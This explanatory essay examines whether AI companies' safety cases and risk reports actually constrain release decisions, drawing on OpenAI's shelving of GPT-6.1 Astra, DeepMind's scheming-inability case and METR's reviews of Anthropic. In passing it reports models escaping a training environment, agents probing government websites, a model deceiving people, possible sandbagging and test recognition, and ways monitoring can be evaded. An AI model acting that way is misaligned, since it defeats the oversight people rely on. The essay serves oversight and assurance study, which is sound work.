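Of the five decisions, this one comes closest to answering all four questions well. OpenAI dropped its launch plan, and a senior safety official gave a reason specific to this model. OpenAI probably also set its standard beforehand. It had raised its alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face incident, and by 3 September it was using an alignment check that could block a model even from internal use.

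The timing allows other explanations. OpenAI had already paused training, AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for the industry to slow down. Holding back a model fitted that message. The shortage of computing power may also have made the decision easier. But the Journal's report described GPT-6.1 Astra as a major improvement at working without human help, which customers would have paid for. A company seeking good publicity also seems unlikely to choose a story about its own product deceiving people.

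Beaumont called the decision a delay and Gangwar called it a cancellation. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. If that model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had missed, OpenAI had to do real work to meet it, but if the standard changed in the meantime, OpenAI only postponed the launch. Both models' scores on the same tests, along with the pass mark, would show which happened.

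Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that fails its tests may never get one. The public can read hundreds of pages about models that companies judged safe enough to release, but knows about GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from a newspaper report and a short statement.

### A pause that followed an incident

OpenAI's training pause shows how easily a reader can mistake the cause of a decision. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape of an internal research model from a restricted training environment on 20 September. OpenAI dates the pause from that day and says it ended on 1 October. But the company announced the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites that summer. KQED's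 *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* presents the disclosure and the pause together, and the order suggests that the disclosure led to the pause.

A company with no safety documents could have made the same decision, since the decision only required noticing that something had gone wrong. The condition for restarting was also easy to meet, since OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Still, the pause led to changes. OpenAI reported in November that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

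On 28 September, while training was paused, OpenAI published its proposal to require safety documentation during training. Training resumed three days later. If OpenAI followed its own proposal, someone had to accept a safety document before the restart, and an auditor could ask to see that document and find out who signed it.

An incident can also create the standard that constrains a later decision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access and built new tests from the failures. Two months later, GPT-6.1 Astra had a similar problem with persistence, and those tests may have helped to catch it. If so, the earlier model's failures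 gave OpenAI a standard for Astra that was recorded in advance.

### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees warned top executives months before the company's models broke out of their test environments. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), they wrote in emails that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

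OpenAI's own account supports part of this. In August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and frontier training, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The employees seem to have been worried about much the same gap. Their emailed objections apparently didn't change the plan, and executives cited the release date as the reason. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to close much of the gap within weeks.

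The episode is only one example. A large company receives many warnings, some of them wrong, and journalists are more likely to hear about the ones that proved right. According to an automated summary in the Straits Times, which reprinted the article, OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October, makes a broader criticism. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, so few people are better placed to know how the reports related to the decisions.

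Robinson objected to OpenAI's reliance on "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. A company that works this way gets much of its safety evidence from customers after the launch, so the safety report published on launch day can't include it. The approach has some merit for faults that appear only in real use, but it works badly when the first failure could be a disaster. Robinson therefore wants AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a catastrophe.

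*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson as saying that his colleagues "try to make good choices" while the company "sprints from one launch to the next". Even if his complaint about the company's culture is right, some of the 12 reports may have changed something. Robinson may know how many of those launches were delayed because of something his team found, and that number would be more useful than the general criticism.

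OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", and it had done both within the previous two weeks. The pause is a poor answer to Robinson, because stopping after a model has escaped is trial and error. Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from customers is a better answer, because OpenAI found the problem in its own tests.

### Greenblatt's prediction

In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that AI companies would go ahead without a strong safety case. By this he meant a case showing that a company's activities carry a total existential risk (a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) of perhaps 0.25% or less. If a company built AI within four years that outperformed the best human experts, Greenblatt thought there was less than a 20% chance that it would produce such a case for that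 AI, and that a company unable to do so was unlikely to hold off on its own.

Greenblatt's first reason is that the case would be extremely hard to make. The company would have to protect its weights from the most capable state hackers, which he thought no company could do in time. It would also have to address scheming. Even if nearly all the evidence turned out well, he expected about a 3% chance that the model was scheming. To reduce the risk to 0.25%, the company would need other precautions that cut it about twelvefold. The obvious way is to monitor and restrict the model so closely that it could do little harm even if it were scheming. He saw perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve a tenfold reduction this way without an unacceptable burden.

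His second reason is that companies have an incentive not to wait for a strong safety case. Waiting might take years, and the company would no longer be competitive. The managers of a relatively careful company can also argue that the world is safer if they stay ahead, because they can use their own models to reduce the dangers from less careful rivals. Greenblatt mostly accepts this argument, but adds that managers will tend to believe it about their own company even if it is false. He therefore expected short delays and modest spending on safety. He thought companies probably wouldn't pause even if they put the existential risk from their work at 5% a year, though some might if they put it above 50%.

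Most of what has happened since fits his prediction. OpenAI paused training for 11 days. Astra came out four weeks after the first warning that it might be Critical, and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the shelved model within 50 days. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public after nine weeks. Axios observed in August that both companies were slowing or limiting some releases but that "neither is stopping".

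GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against Greenblatt's worry that people were designing safety tests whose bad results would not change anyone's actions, because in this case a bad result apparently did. The restriction of Mythos Preview also counts against the most cynical version of his view, since Anthropic gave up sales to the public without any known order to do so. One of his supporting observations, that few companies had officially suggested it might ever be good to slow down, is also outdated. Siddiqui reported that by September 2026 Altman was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals.

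None of these decisions tests Greenblatt's main prediction, because the systems were less capable than the ones he had in mind and the delays lasted weeks. The companies also mostly stopped when they found evidence of danger, whereas a strong safety case would require them to stop when they lacked evidence of safety. The Opus 4 and Astra decisions come closest to this stricter rule. In both cases the company acted because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, but it added safeguards and went ahead with the release. A clear counterexample to Greenblatt's prediction would be a company that held back a finished, profitable model for a year because it could not complete the safety case, while its rivals released theirs.

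### What outsiders can't see, and the records that would show it

An outsider sees what a company did with the results it got, and has to guess what it would have done with worse ones. The outsider can learn little from a single release, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reader thinks the constraint and justification hypotheses are equally likely for a company. If safety assessments constrain the company, they delay 30% of its releases. If they don't, it still blames safety for delaying 5% of its releases, perhaps to cover for unfinished software. One punctual release lowers the probability of constraint only from 50% to 42%, because punctual releases are common under both hypotheses. One delay blamed on safety raises the probability from 50% to 86%. But if an unconstrained company would blame safety for delaying 20% of its releases, the same delay raises the probability only to 60%.

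A long series of releases is more informative. With the original figures, and if the releases are independent, 12 punctual launches in a row would lower the probability that the company is constrained to about 2.5%. But this result depends heavily on how often a constrained company's models fail. If the company built its models so carefully that only 5% needed a delay, the reader would learn nothing from the 12 launches. This is one reason to look at the number of failed tests as well as the number of late releases.

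OpenAI should already have many of the relevant records. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its staff write one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on the design and effectiveness of its safeguards. A group of senior staff then reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. Other companies will have different paperwork, but an auditor could ask them for similar records.

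| Question | Records to ask for | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Was the standard recorded first? | Dated versions of the framework, test plans and pass marks | Changes made after the first results came in |
| Could the result have failed it? | Results for every version of the model, including abandoned ones | Failures, and tests that staff dropped or repeated after a failure |
| Did a plan change? | Launch calendars, and messages to customers and partners | Dates or terms of access that moved after a report arrived |
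| Was the assessment the cause? | Advice to the leaders and their replies, incident logs, forecasts of computing capacity, letters from officials | The reasons people gave at the time, and which event came first |

Much of this is too sensitive to publish, because a list of failed safeguards would help attackers and a launch calendar would help competitors. But a company could safely publish how many times in a year its advisory group asked for a delay or a change, how often the leaders agreed, and how many models they abandoned. If the group never asked for anything, or the leaders never agreed, readers would have good reason to doubt that the reports constrained anyone.

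The rules on risk assessment may not cover the most interesting decisions, which are those to withhold a model. The process in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around human oversight. GPT-6.1 Astra was never released publicly, so the process may not have required OpenAI to write the assessment that stopped it.

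## Checking whether the argument was built to reach its conclusion

A safety document can reach decision-makers in time and still mislead them if its authors started from the conclusion. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, affects honest people too, and authors who know that a launch depends on their conclusion have a strong reason to believe it. Outsiders can often see signs of this bias in the document.

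### How bias gets into a safety case

In early 2026, Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, since a model that good might speed up AI development dangerously. Most of the existing tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The evaluator METR later saw the questions, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists their faults. Staff were told at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher danger level in or out. The most important table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so all 16 people would have given that answer even if each had put the chance at 40%.

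Five people gave more worrying answers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the same survey, three thought a replacement was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found nothing in them to suggest that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

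Following up on only one kind of answer distorts a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose 20 of 100 employees think a model is good enough and 80 don't, but one in ten in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. The survey then has 26 yes answers, six too many. If the company talks only to those 26 people and corrects every mistake, 18 yes answers remain, two too few, because nobody has gone back to the two people who said no by accident.

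Authors can also narrow a claim until the evidence fits it. Suppose six of Heron's thirty testers get an attack past the filter, all by spreading their questions over several conversations. The authors could then add "in a single conversation" to the top claim, "Heron will not give an amateur meaningful help". The new claim may well be true, and it would be fair if the company also stopped customers from opening a second conversation. But if customers can open as many as they like, the safety case no longer covers the attack that worked.

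A reader can catch this by comparing the claim with earlier versions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes the comparison easier by starting with a list of changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anyone with both reports can check whether a model that falls below a new threshold would also have fallen below the old one.

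Bias is hardest to spot when a company openly states a doubt and then ignores it. The same August report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. A reader needs to know how much Anthropic's risk estimate would then rise, because stating a limitation is only a disclaimer if it never changes a number or a decision.

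### Whether writing a safety case clouds or clears the mind

Nancy Leveson thinks the trouble starts when an engineer's job is to show that a system is safe. The engineer will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find plenty, because even a dangerous system behaves well most of the time. The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of this kind. Leveson proposes that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe and report what they find.

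Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar complaint about AI research. He expects safety cases to have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, making their beliefs less accurate, because safety cases put them in the position of arguing that a model is safe.

Joshua Clymer, who led the work on the sixteen safety arguments described earlier, expects nearly the opposite. He thinks safety cases will be valuable mostly because they make researchers think more clearly. While working out how anyone could justify a claim of safety, for example, he noticed that a fault might be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in ordinary use. An argument might turn one copy of a model hostile, and that copy might then turn all the others by passing the argument on. He concluded that developers should use a mixture of models with different weaknesses, an idea he says he would not otherwise be considering.

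Clymer and Greenblatt could both be right. Clymer was asking what would have to be true for a future system to be safe and had no product to defend, while a researcher who writes the case for a finished model three weeks before launch does have one. Both men are reporting personal impressions, but it would be fairly easy to test them by giving two groups of researchers the same test results with a dozen planted flaws, asking one group to write a safety case and the other to estimate the risk, and counting how many flaws each group reported.

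### How much a favourable case should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule shows why it matters how the authors would have treated bad evidence. The rule gives the probability that a system is safe once a favourable safety case has appeared:

P(safe | favourable case) = P(favourable case | safe) × P(safe) ÷ P(favourable case)

In this invented example, a reader starts out 90% confident that a system is safe. The company would produce a favourable case 95% of the time if the system were safe, and 80% of the time if it were not, because its writers are good at explaining problems away. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe, and 855 of those get a favourable case. The other 100 are unsafe, and 80 of those get one. So 855 of the 935 favourable cases describe safe systems, and a favourable case raises the reader's confidence from 90% to about 91%.

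If the company is much stricter and would produce a favourable case for only 10% of unsafe systems, then 855 of 865 favourable cases describe safe systems. Confidence rises to about 99%, even though the two documents might look the same.

| How often an unsafe system gets a favourable case | Confidence after a favourable case | Confidence if the company can't produce one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 91% | 69% |
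| 10% | 99% | 33% |

The last column helps explain why a company might prefer the lenient process. A strict process reassures people more when it succeeds, but it damages the company's plans more when it fails.

A favourable case is better evidence of safety when something makes such a case harder to produce for an unsafe system, as an outside reviewer can. Length and polish don't help much, because a company that hires better writers gets more favourable cases for safe and unsafe systems alike. Suppose the reviewer would endorse 90% of favourable cases about safe systems but only 25% of those about unsafe ones. If the lenient company publishes a favourable case and the reviewer endorses it, the reader's confidence rises to about 97%. If the reviewer would endorse 90% of both, it stays at 91%.

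Nobody knows the real figures for any AI company, but a reader can get some idea from how often the company has concluded that a model was not safe enough, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and from how well the case has withstood attempts to find flaws in it.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, breaks a step in a safety case. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as when an amateur uses Heron to break into a hospital. Others discredit the evidence. If four of the thirty testers gave up after three days, the company learned less from their failure than it thought. Still others break the link between true evidence and the conclusion. When the security consultant published attack code written by Heron, both sub-claims were still true, but the amateur got the help anyway.

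Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts the search for defeaters at the centre of the work. Its aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Authors lay out the case as claims, arguments and evidence, and justify each step from one to the next. Reviewers go through the steps and list the defeaters for each. They also ask whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison behind Bayes' rule. They may then build a counter-case, an organised argument that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. (A company can ask for something similar from its own staff in the form of a dissent report.)

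Safety case authors can answer a defeater with new evidence, or change the system or the claim so that it no longer applies. If they can do neither, they have to treat it as a residual doubt, which means estimating the risk, explaining it to the decision-maker, and getting that person to accept it. This rule addresses doubts that authors list and then forget. But the standard of indefeasible confidence is very demanding, since nobody can prove that they have thought of every credible doubt. In practice, reviewers treat it as met when they stop finding new doubts, which depends on how hard they look.

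### The outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a real AI safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly working against its developers. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Their paper is dated 23 April 2026, thirteen months after the model first became available.

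DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need to be as stealthy as the best humans and have situational awareness, a basic understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not stealthy enough or not aware enough. If harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it.

The reviewers challenged the premise that harm requires both. DeepMind had argued that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers looked for cases in which someone caused enormous harm without any stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August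 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary checks failed.

DeepMind could reply that these were accidents, and that people would be more suspicious of a saboteur. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike update alone refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, and a hostile model could disguise a destructive change as an ordinary engineering mistake. The premise is more plausible for a long campaign of sabotage, in which the model would have to avoid suspicion repeatedly. If DeepMind had claimed only that, its safety case would have been narrower but easier to defend.

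The evidence for the premise was also weaker than DeepMind's labels for it suggested. DeepMind described its support for the point about oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making an intuitive comparison with human employees. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited "expert consensus" and two sources, but Barrett and colleagues think those sources show at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, which doesn't establish that a model without a basic level of it is harmless.

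Several important terms had no clear meaning:

- DeepMind did not say how much damage counts as "severe harm", and an earlier paper from the company had left that question to society. The reviewers had to supply their own definition, which also includes 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.
- The "AI model" might be the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
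- "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain Search, Android and Chrome. Use across the whole company would call for much stronger evidence.

The case also needed an expiry condition. It relied on the model lacking situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth, but DeepMind was working to build these abilities because they make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what behaviour would make the case invalid.

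The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked the same abilities in real use. They decided not to publish point estimates in the main text because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who applied Bayes' rule found that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but that the output was not directly useful. Anyone who applies it to another safety case should expect a similar result.

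DeepMind had listed some defeaters of its own, which was useful to outsiders, but then said that the case would hold in the near future anyway. It did not estimate how large the remaining risks were or explain why they were acceptable. In one of their three counter-cases, the reviewers build on DeepMind's doubts about human oversight, adding that AI systems may produce work faster than people can check it. In another, they question whether tests of behaviour can rule out a model that deliberately does badly. In the third, they argue that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation that made it and how it works.

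Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for making a clear claim about what the model could not do, which avoided the harder problem of proving that the model had good intentions. They also credited DeepMind with designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use. They considered the case more explicit about its structure and its dependence on test results than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

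They could not establish whether the safety case had informed the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is severe if DeepMind only meant to try out a method. Still, DeepMind is responsible for clearing up the ambiguity, and could do so with one sentence naming the decision and the person who made it.

The review is also biased. Following Leveson's advice, the team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and people who look for faults will find some in almost any document. Bloomfield, a co-author, helped invent the method, and some of the complaints are that DeepMind didn't follow the method's notation. So the number of objections is weak evidence of how flawed the safety case is. The CrowdStrike example and the missing definition of internal deployment are convincing because any reader can check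 them without trusting the reviewers.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had far more contact with the company it reviews, and its work shows how much the date of a review matters. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR had seen redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. But the review appeared on 28 October 2025, when Opus 4 had already been on sale for five months.

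With Opus 4.6, the gap was shorter. Anthropic had said its sabotage risk report would follow shortly after the launch, and METR began its official review on 11 February 2026. METR asked for more information on over two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February. By 3 March, Anthropic had revised its report enough for METR to drop two significant objections and six minor ones. The review may also have affected Anthropic's practice, since METR recommended that it increase the share of coding sessions it monitored from 10% to nearly all.

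METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The people who approved the launch could not have had that evidence, so a reader judging whether the report justified the release has to set it aside. METR did not say what it would have concluded without it.

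METR (2026) came closer to answering that question in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied on the staff survey. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based only on the evidence presented there. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but because of its own test results and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. Anthropic had probably reached the right answer with an inadequate argument, and judging the report by whether anything bad happened would not have revealed that.

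The same pattern recurred on 5 November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models had been low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came almost four months after that date, which limited its use as an early warning. A separate review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was less thorough. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version, without the access that Anthropic has since promised to outside evaluators.

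METR did examine Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November. METR (2026) dates its observations to 23 September, 47 days earlier. METR had ordinary programming access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text, which METR then approved for the system card. METR later learned much more for a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined the same early version of the model and was published four days before the release.

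In the Opus 4.6 and February reviews, Anthropic could veto publication. It never did, and METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so they could have noticed if the review never appeared. For the October study, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say when it had done so and whether the redactions mattered. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other AI developers. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders would most like to see the evidence when it is ambiguous, but here they have to rely on METR's judgment.

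### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has used outside testers before, describing them as a protection against "self-confirmation". Its newer arrangement is meant to give outsiders access during training. On 16 November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work with OpenAI's internal systems, starting with assessments of models during training and internal use.

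Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo lists four questions, the first of which is whether training encourages such attempts. OpenAI's announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), turns the same questions into claims for Apollo to assess, the first of which is that training did not encourage them. The difference is small, but an assessor who follows Leveson's advice would do better to start from Apollo's wording.

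METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the access it has. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will also be able to read safety case documentation. That may let outsiders find out how far OpenAI has got with its plan to require such documents during training.

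All this is earlier than most of METR's work at Anthropic, but some of the limits on publication are tighter. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about these models, and an early review of them could make the most difference. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members could act on them even if nobody else sees them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

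| Review | When the reviewers came in | Limits on what they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's case, by Barrett and colleagues | After DeepMind published it | Few, as they worked from public documents |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, by METR | 11 February 2026, after release | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| February 2026 risk report, by METR | 6 March 2026, after release | Anthropic could redact or veto |
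| Mythos 5.2, by METR | By 23 September 2026, before release | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| AI research at Anthropic, by METR | By October 2026, before the release of Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| OpenAI's training and internal use, by Apollo Research | Announced in November 2026, for models in training and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions; staff remarks need confirmation |
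| OpenAI's alignment tests, by Transluce | Early December 2026 | OpenAI can ask for redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the flaw is in a safety argument, the public could see only the repaired version and never learn that the company had been prepared to rely on the flawed one. METR addressed this at Anthropic by publishing a review of the original document alongside a review of the revised one, and the assessors at OpenAI could do the same.

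Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who noted that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees tell reviewers what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce agrees with the critics that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

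Von Arx has a good point about internal messages, because an assessor who reads only finished documents sees only the reasons left in after editing. The staff survey at Anthropic looked much better in the published summary than in the original questionnaire, and METR could tell only because Anthropic shared the questionnaire.

### Whether companies should write risk reports instead

If the trouble comes from having to argue that a system is safe, companies could instead report how dangerous it is. Haddon-Cave took a step in this direction when he suggested that the Ministry of Defence rename safety cases "risk cases". Greenblatt, who expects strong safety cases to be out of reach, recommends risk reports for AI companies. Because people disagree so much about the dangers, he would rather have companies collect and publish the relevant evidence. Clymer is enthusiastic about safety cases as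 an aid to thought, but he also thinks risk reports are the better format for now. They take less work, and governments are more likely to accept them because they restrict AI development less.

A risk report does allow an honest answer to a question that a safety case handles badly. If Heron has one chance in fifty of contributing to a serious attack this year, a risk report can include that figure, but anyone writing a safety case must either give up or find a claim that is still true.

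The objection from York follows from the view of Feakins and colleagues that a safety case should influence the design. A company can estimate the risk of a finished model quite accurately without doing anything to reduce it, and renaming the document won't lead the company to filter its training data. Safety cases are unpopular with governments because they restrict which systems can go ahead, but that restriction also gives them a chance of stopping an unsafe one. York's engineers do make some allowance for existing systems, as in Kelly and McDermid's advice on late safety cases.

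METR's reviews add a practical reason for doubt, because the documents it criticised were already risk reports. In them Anthropic argued that the risks were low or very low, and used a survey that leaned towards that answer. The August 2026 report still consists largely of reassuring claims. Its headings describe various harms as "low", "unlikely" or "likely to be mitigated", although some say only "somewhat likely", which is to Anthropic's credit. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is hardly an outside opinion. An author who expects the launch to go ahead has the same reason to prefer a low risk estimate as a verdict of "safe".

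For a model that already exists, a risk report is probably more honest than a safety case, because the company doesn't have to pretend that it could have designed the model differently. At the start of a project, a risk report is a poor substitute for a safety case. In either document, readers should look for the level of risk at which the company would have stopped.

### A checklist for readers

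1. Write down the top claim in your own words. If you can't say who will use the system, with which tools and how much harm would count as a failure, the authors haven't made a claim that anyone can test.
2. Compare the claim and its thresholds with the previous version, and with what customers and staff can actually do.
3. Take the main piece of evidence and ask how likely the authors would have been to get it if the system were dangerous.
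4. Look for second checks that the authors applied only to bad news, such as repeated tests or follow-up interviews.
5. For each limitation, find out how much it could change the conclusion and who accepted that risk.
6. Spend half an hour looking for a counter-example to the premise that the argument most depends on. Ordinary accidents are a good place to start.
7. Check when outside reviewers came in, what the company refused to show them, and who could edit or block what they wrote.

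## Writing the claims before the results are known

Heron could add "in a single conversation" to its top claim because the wording was still open to change when the results of the attacks were known. Pre-registration removes that freedom. Researchers record the claim, the test and the rule for judging it before they know the results, and they store the record where others can check it later. Medicine and psychology adopted the practice long before anyone suggested it for AI, and researchers have compared results with and without it in both fields.

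### How medicine and psychology came to register studies

The logician Charles Peirce argued in 1878 that scientists should state a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. Chambers and Tzavella recount in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (2022) that no law required anything similar until 1997, when an American statute introduced registration for clinical trials. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 an international committee of medical editors required registration as a condition of publication.

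The most important entry is the primary outcome, the measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. A trial of a heart drug may track deaths, heart attacks, strokes, blood pressure and several other outcomes. If the researchers can choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, an ineffective drug is more likely to look effective, because any one of these measures could improve by chance.

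Psychologists went further with the registered report, which journals began to offer in 2013. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before collecting any data, so reviewers can ask for changes while they are still easy to make. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide from 2025, adds that later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval. Authors can still run other analyses if they label them as unplanned.

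### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded each trial between 1970 and 2012, at more than $500,000 a year. Researchers had preregistered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 and all 25 published in 2000 or later. Researchers nearly always publish trials of this size, so unpublished failures were unlikely to distort the comparison between the two groups.

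The treatment significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 older trials (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 newer ones (8%). In 12 of the newer trials, the treatment significantly improved some other cardiovascular measure, which the researchers might have reported as the main result if they hadn't already named a different one. The newer trials' success rate would then have been close to the old rate, at between 48% and 56%, depending on whether the two successful trials were among the 12.

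This is suggestive, but registration arrived alongside other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some rival explanations. Tougher competitors don't explain the drop, since 60% of the older trials and 64% of the newer ones compared the drug with a placebo. Drug companies helped fund 23 of the 25 newer trials, which should have pushed the results the other way. It is harder to rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving new treatments less to add. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin therefore don't claim that registration caused the drop.

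The older trials in their lists more often measured stand-ins for health, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a treatment may improve without preventing any deaths. This difference can't explain much of the gap, because the gap remains among trials whose primary outcome was death or an event such as a stroke. On a rough count, 7 of 14 older trials of this kind found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 newer ones.

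### Registered reports and ordinary papers

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They consider it plausible that registered reports suffer less from selective publication, false positives, or both.

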